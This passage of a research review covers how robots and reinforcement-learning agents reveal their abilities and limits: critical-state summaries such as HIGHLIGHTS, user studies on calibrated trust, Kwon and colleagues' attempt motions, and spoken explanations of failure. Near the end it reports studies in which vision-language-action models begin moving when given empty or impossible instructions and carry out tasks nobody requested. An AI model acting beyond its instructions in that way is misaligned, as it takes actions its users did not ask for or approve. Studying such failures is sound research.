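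Huang and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is the responsibility and mental effort it demands from the user, who has to know the task. *CRiDiT* (2026), a small study of AI-supported decisions in hiring, finance and law, suggests how much expertise can matter. Experts had well-calibrated trust on 35 of 84 recorded steps, compared with 6 of 60 for non-experts. Non-experts in finance trusted the AI too much on 20 of 27 steps and were never well calibrated. But hiring experts also trusted it too much on 15 of 34 steps. These figures somewhat overstate distrust because every session began in under-trust by design.

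The user must also notice which kinds of critical states are missing from the examples and work out whether the omission means anything. For instance, a car might show her ten critical states, none of which involves a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. In the earlier driving studies, people who had seen only one strategy tended to expect it everywhere, so users may draw the wrong conclusion from such a gap. Huang assumes that people generalize between states as the robot's network does. This is a strong assumption because two scenes that are close together in the network's internal representation may look quite different to a person.

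Finally, the robot's own value estimates determine which states the user sees. If the network hasn't learned that a situation is dangerous, its Q-values there may be nearly equal, and the user will never see that situation. To discover the robot's worst blind spots, the user then has to notice which situations are missing.

People may find bad policies harder to judge than good ones, even when they see risky states. *xSRL* (2024) tested this with 270 participants, using explanations of how an agent behaves in the states with the highest estimated risk. People correctly answered 69% of questions about safe agents and 48% of questions about unsafe ones. Adding an overview of the whole policy raised these figures to 77% and 60%. This may be because people expect agents to behave sensibly, and safe agents do so more often.

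Huang and colleagues leave open what to do about a robot that performs very well in training but has the wrong critical states. They suspect people shouldn't trust it, because it probably hasn't understood the task and will fail in unfamiliar situations. Their less-trained driving policy fits this suspicion. It crashed only about 9% more often than the other policy, but it had two false positives and failed in some simple situations. One example can't establish the rule, though, and a false positive might also come from a harmless error in the Q-values. Even a good driver can be overcautious at empty crosswalks.

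### Highlights and other summaries

Amir and Amir (2018) independently proposed a similar method in *HIGHLIGHTS* the same year. Their algorithm measures a state's importance by subtracting the *worst* Q-value from the best, and shows a short clip of what happens before and after each important state. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids clips that are too similar.

The choice of measure affects which states people see:

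| Q-values | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10, 9, 9, 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 10, 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, one action is disastrous and the other three are fine. HIGHLIGHTS ranks this state as highly as the one in the first row, where only one action is any good. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may make little sense when there are many actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one.

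They tested the method with three agents that had learned to play Ms. Pac-Man for different lengths of time. Participants watched five clips of each of two agents and chose one to play for them, earning a bonus if they picked the better one. In the first experiment, 40 people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips or clips from the start of the game. The opening clips were particularly misleading, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment with 48 people, the more varied clips helped participants tell the two weakest agents apart, which was the hardest comparison.

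Participants' confidence often didn't match their accuracy. Amir and Amir suspect that people think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out, which also makes false negatives hard to spot. They add that a poorly trained agent has less accurate Q-values and so may select less useful clips.

Later results have been mixed. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to identify agents' priorities, such as whether a car prioritized speed or staying in the right-hand lane. In a Pac-Man study with 159 participants, people did better with HIGHLIGHTS videos than with randomly sampled clips. In a highway simulator study with 127 participants, there was no significant difference, and the researchers suggest that the highway allowed too little variety in behavior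 for the choice of clips to matter. Charts that broke down an action's expected reward into its sources helped in both studies, though people were no more satisfied with them than with the HIGHLIGHTS videos. Because the task measured how well people understood an agent's objective, the results don't show whether critical states help people anticipate failures.

Few studies could show whether seeing critical states helps people trust a robot the right amount. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lists eight works that summarize agents by critical states and 13 that use sequences of behavior. Of the 238 papers in the survey that deal directly with explaining reinforcement learning, only 55 tested their method on users, and only 55 compared it with another explanation method.

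Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, used text instead of clips by having a language model summarize records of an agent's behavior. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS videos, but it made no significant difference to how well they could match a summary to the right agent, so preference, like confidence, is poor evidence that people have learned from an explanation.

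A summary can also adapt to what the person believes, as Lee and colleagues' lessons do. A method published in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) estimates the person's beliefs about the agent's reward and selects the demonstrations that would do most to correct them.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) provides the most direct recent evidence on trust. Participants corrected an agent in a grid world, then decided whether to accept an updated version. They tended to assume that their feedback had helped, even though the researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse. Showing the old and new policies side by side, in a situation where their scores differed most, made people significantly better at detecting whether the update had helped or harmed, and improved the calibration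 of their trust.

To find the revealing situations, Solomon and colleagues scored both policies with a reward function that they had also explained to the participants. Because this method doesn't rely on the agent's own estimates, it avoids one of the main weaknesses of critical states. But it requires a trustworthy way to score behavior, which is much easier to write down for a grid world than for a car in traffic.

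## Using motion to show what a robot cannot do and why

Even a robot that a person trusts appropriately will sometimes get stuck, and how the person responds depends on what they think went wrong. Kwon and colleagues (2018) studied one simple kind of incapability, in which the robot's hand has to reach a final position x_d but can't move past a failure point x_f. For example, if the robot grasps a cup that is too heavy to lift, x_f is where it grasped the cup and x_d is a point above it.

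To help a robot or judge its limits, an onlooker needs to know what it was trying to do and why it couldn't. The onlooker may not be able to tell either from the failure alone. A robot that closes its gripper around a cup and stops might have been about to lift, push or pull the cup. It might have stopped because the cup is heavy, the robot's software crashed or it is waiting for permission.

Earlier robots signaled trouble by moving back and forth in front of an obstacle or by repeating the failed action. Other researchers designed expressive motions by hand for particular situations. Kwon and colleagues wanted a robot to work out a suitable motion itself for any task.

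### Moving everything except the hand

Their solution is the attempt motion, in which the robot keeps its hand at x_f and moves the rest of its body in a way that resembles success. With the heavy cup, the elbow rises while the hand stays still. The researchers simulated a PR2, a two-armed research robot whose arms each have seven joints, one more than needed to hold the hand in a given position and orientation. The extra joint lets the arm move while the hand stays still, which an arm with six joints on a fixed base generally could not do.

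An optimizer searches for the motion with the lowest cost, where the cost is high if the motion looks unlike success or jumps abruptly from one pose to the next. The difficulty is in defining what "looks like success" means when the hand, the most important part, can't take part. Kwon and colleagues compared three definitions:

| What the robot imitates | Lifting a heavy cup | Pushing a fixed shelf |
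|---|---|---|
| The change in its joint configuration during success | The elbow moves down | The robot backs away, as if pulling |
| The movement of its elbow and shoulder during success | The elbow rises | The robot swings to the left |
| The movement of its *hand* during success, using the elbow, shoulder and base | The elbow rises | The robot moves toward the shelf |

The first two definitions copy movements that are side effects of completing the task. When an arm extends to push a shelf, for example, its elbow tucks inward, so copying only the elbow's movement makes the robot swing sideways. The hand's movement defines the task, so the third definition has the other body parts make that movement. It was the only one that worked for both tasks. It also gave sensible motions for pulling a locked cabinet, turning a locked door handle and pushing a shelf sideways.

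The cost must also balance direction against size, because people can easily miss a small movement in exactly the right direction. Penalizing the squared difference between the two movements produced a push that was barely visible. A dot product, which rewards large movements, produced an exaggerated lift with the elbow twisting inward. The researchers chose a generalization of the dot product:

d = −‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖ (cos θ)ᵏ

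Here v₁ is the movement of a body part, v₂ is the movement the hand should have made, and θ is the angle between them. Lower values are better, and a larger k makes direction matter more. Suppose that ‖v₂‖ = 1 and the robot can choose between a short, perfectly aligned movement and a longer one that is about 46 degrees off:

| Movement | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 0.2, cos θ = 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
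| Length 0.4, cos θ = 0.7 | −0.28 | −0.14 | −0.02 |

The longer movement scores higher when k = 1, which gives the ordinary dot product, but the aligned one scores higher when k = 3. k should be odd, since an even power would score a movement in exactly the wrong direction as highly as one in the right direction. The researchers used k = 9 to compare the three costs and k = 3 for the motions they showed to participants.

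The researchers chose the cost and the distance measure by looking at the motions. No participant compared the three costs, so the user studies can show that the chosen motions work, but not that they work better than motions from the other two costs. The method is fast enough to use during a task, taking about half a second when the robot's base stays still and a few seconds when it can move.

### Speed, repetition and understanding

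After an attempt, the robot reverses the motion to return to where it got stuck. To find the best speed, Kwon and colleagues showed 60 people three versions, in which the attempt was faster than the return, slower, or the same speed. The version with the faster attempt did best, and 58% ranked it first. The researchers had already told these participants what the robot was trying to do and why it couldn't, so the ratings show which version seemed clearest to people who knew both. In another study with 60 people, three repetitions made the robot's goal and the cause of its failure clearer than a single attempt did.

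The main study tested 120 people, recruited online, who didn't know the robot's goal or why it failed. They watched videos of the simulated PR2 in five tasks. Half saw attempt motions and half saw repeated failure, in which the robot backed away from the failure point and returned to it three times at the same speeds. Participants described the goal and the cause of failure in their own words, then rated and ranked lists of possible answers.

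Of the people who saw attempt motions, 95% ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% of those who saw repeated failure. The correct cause had an average rank of 1.98 with attempt motions and 3.02 with repeated failure. Ranking the five possible causes at random would give an average of 3, so people seem to have learned almost nothing about the cause from watching repeated failure.

The average ratings for each task, which Huang includes in her dissertation, show where the improvement came from (5 means strong agreement with the correct answer):

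| Task | Goal: attempt | Goal: repeated failure | Cause: attempt | Cause: repeated failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a heavy cup | 4.9 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Pull a locked cabinet | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Turn a locked handle | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Push a fixed shelf | 4.3 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Push a shelf sideways | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

Nearly all the improvement in understanding the goal came from the two pushing tasks. In the other tasks, a hand on a cup or door handle already made the goal obvious. Understanding of the cause improved in every task, but for the heavy cup, the paper's leading example, the average rating was still below the midpoint of 3.

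One reason may be that the list also included "The robot was not strong enough", which the researchers accepted as a second plausible answer because their method can't distinguish a heavy cup from a weak robot. The two explanations amount to much the same thing for this cup, but they lead to different expectations about the next object. Someone who thinks the cup is unusually heavy will expect the robot to manage an ordinary one, while someone who thinks the robot is weak may not.

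The method also covers only failures in which something blocks the hand's movement. It can't show that the robot can't grasp or see an object.

### Trust in a robot that fails

At the end of the study, participants saw both kinds of motion and compared the two robots. They rated the one that made attempt motions as more trustworthy (3.4 against 2.7 out of 5) and were more willing to collaborate with it (3.9 against 2.7). They also wanted to help it more.

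Comparing the robots directly probably exaggerated the difference between them. Participants rated the repeated-failure robot only 1.7 for how easy it was to tell its goal, although 60% of those who had seen that robot on its own had ranked the correct goal first. The trust ratings came from the same comparison, so the difference in trust may be exaggerated too.

The study also doesn't show that the extra trust was warranted. Both robots failed at the same tasks, so neither was more capable. Trusting the expressive robot more would make sense if people understood its limits better or could help it more effectively, but the study didn't test whether participants could predict its next failure or fix the current one. Walker likewise treats transparency and trustworthiness as related but distinct.

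Later studies suggest that people's trust after a failure depends heavily on how the robot performs next. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people bet money on either a coin toss or a robot's next attempt to pick up and place an object. Successful attempts after a failure restored people's willingness to bet on the robot, without any apology or explanation. Bets are a better measure than trust ratings here, because people have to commit to a prediction when they bet.

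*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that trust in a delivery robot rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and fell to 57.0 after a failure. An apology with facial and audio expressions restored some of the lost trust but was no substitute for performing well.

### The grid world behind the idea

The 2018 paper has no model of how an observer's beliefs change. Huang's dissertation later connected attempt motions to her belief-update framework using another grid world, in which dark-grey squares block the way to both goals. The dark blue goal is worth 10 and the light blue goal is worth 1. The observer doesn't know which goal is worth more, whether the grey squares are walls, or how many steps the robot has power for (one to ten, or unlimited), which gives 44 candidate descriptions of the robot.

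For each candidate, the observer judges how useful a movement would be and whether it would be physically possible. If the robot makes a movement that would be impossible under a candidate, the observer assigns that candidate a probability of zero.

When the robot can't reach either goal, every action has a Q-value of zero, so its movements can't show which goal it prefers. Huang tries two solutions. One assumes that people take closeness to a goal as a sign that the robot values it, and the other assumes that they notice which goal the robot's movements point toward. Under either assumption, the best behavior is to approach the dark-blue goal and then move back and forth near the barrier. In her examples, this raises the probability the observer assigns to the true description above 0.75 or even 0.95.

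The back-and-forth movement is informative because a robot that stopped at the barrier might have run out of power. Once it has moved more than ten times, the only remaining possibility is that its power is unlimited.

Huang describes the attempt motion as a heuristic inspired by this behavior. The robot gets as close as it can to what success would look like, then repeats the motion. But the optimization that produces the motion includes no candidate descriptions or probabilities, so it never checks whether the same movement might suggest a different task or cause. Evidence that people interpret the motion correctly therefore has to come from the user study.

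### Whether people read motion correctly

Another experiment from the lab shows how easily people can misread a robot's movements. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had 17 students teach a real PR2 robot to sort objects into bins. Whenever a student picked up an object, the robot looked at the bin where it expected the object to go, turning its head more slowly if it was less confident. The researchers didn't tell the students what the gaze meant, to see whether they would understand it on their own.

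Nine of the 17 participants understood the robot's gaze. The others thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or was nodding to show that it understood. Almost nobody noticed the differences in speed. The gaze improved teaching only for those who understood it, although with so few participants, all from one university, this is only a trend.

The same paper reports an online study in which 87 people taught sorting rules to a virtual character. The character moved to the bin it had in mind and stated its guess. In one version, it couldn't take shape into account and so could never learn one of the two rules. Its guesses made people more aware of this limit, but only after they had given extra examples to try to teach the rule, and the guesses didn't show why the character couldn't learn it.

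Attempt motions may be easier to interpret than gaze because the robot is already touching the object and its movement resembles a person straining. Even so, motion tends to be less clear than words. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, asked 210 people to predict what a four-legged robot would do next:

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
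| Body movement | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

Body movement made people more accurate but slightly less confident than no signal, and it didn't significantly change their trust. The test gave text an advantage over movement, since the text could read "TURNING LEFT" when "Turn Left" was one of the possible answers. The researchers also hadn't optimized the body movements for clarity, and the robot was signaling an intention, not a failure.

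Attempt motions leave out some problems, such as when a robot is physically capable of a task but unsure what it is seeing. Motion may be able to express that uncertainty too. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) designed arm movements to express confidence, curiosity, hesitation and fear, using pauses, retreats, sideways looks and shivering. Of 55 viewers, 47 recognized the confident movement, 38 the fearful one, 34 the hesitant one and 29 the curious one. Viewers saw all four together, which probably made them easier to tell apart. Even viewers who recognize hesitation don't know what the robot is unsure about.

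When a robot can speak, expressive motion may add little. In *ELEGNT*, Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025) built a lamp-like robot at Apple and filmed it failing to reach a point beyond its range. In one version, it moved as far as it could and announced the error. In the other, it also hesitated, stretched, looked back at the user and shook its head before speaking. The 21 participants' ratings of intelligence, engagement and willingness to interact were not significantly higher for the expressive version. One participant thought even the plain version "seemed to struggle", and another warned that users might grow impatient with the extra movement.

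### Explaining limits in words

Language can convey causes that a blocked arm can't show through motion. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to help immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but trust recovered better over time when the robot gave one.

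An explanation can also tell the user how to fix the problem. The wheelchair-mounted robot in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) says aloud why it can't do a task, and offers the task again once the user has helped fix the problem. This addresses the practical purpose of communicating the "why" more directly than asking viewers to rank possible causes. However, the test on the real robot was only a pilot, and the experimenters gave the commands.

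A robot has to recognize that it can't do a task before it can explain this through motion or speech. Kwon and colleagues assume that the robot already knows where its hand is stuck and where the hand should have gone. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and researchers are training some of these models to refuse impossible requests. *RationalVLA* (2025) adds an output for rejecting an instruction. *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025) also trains its model to explain refusals, including when the arm can't physically make the requested motion. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated the impossible commands and the explanations for this training from images of the scene. The robot therefore learns to give plausible explanations but may not learn to detect its own limits.

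*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests whether robot agents refuse when they should. Its impossible tasks include putting a keyboard in a cup that is too small for it and carrying out requests that need abilities the robot lacks.

Existing models can fail even to stay still when they have no task or an impossible one. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six versions of such models in simulation, and all six started moving in every trial, even when the instruction was empty. Two versions of the GR00T model also moved when the instruction was impossible to carry out. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not stop any of the six. Training one model not to move kept it from completing tasks nobody had asked for, but it still started moving when given an impossible instruction.
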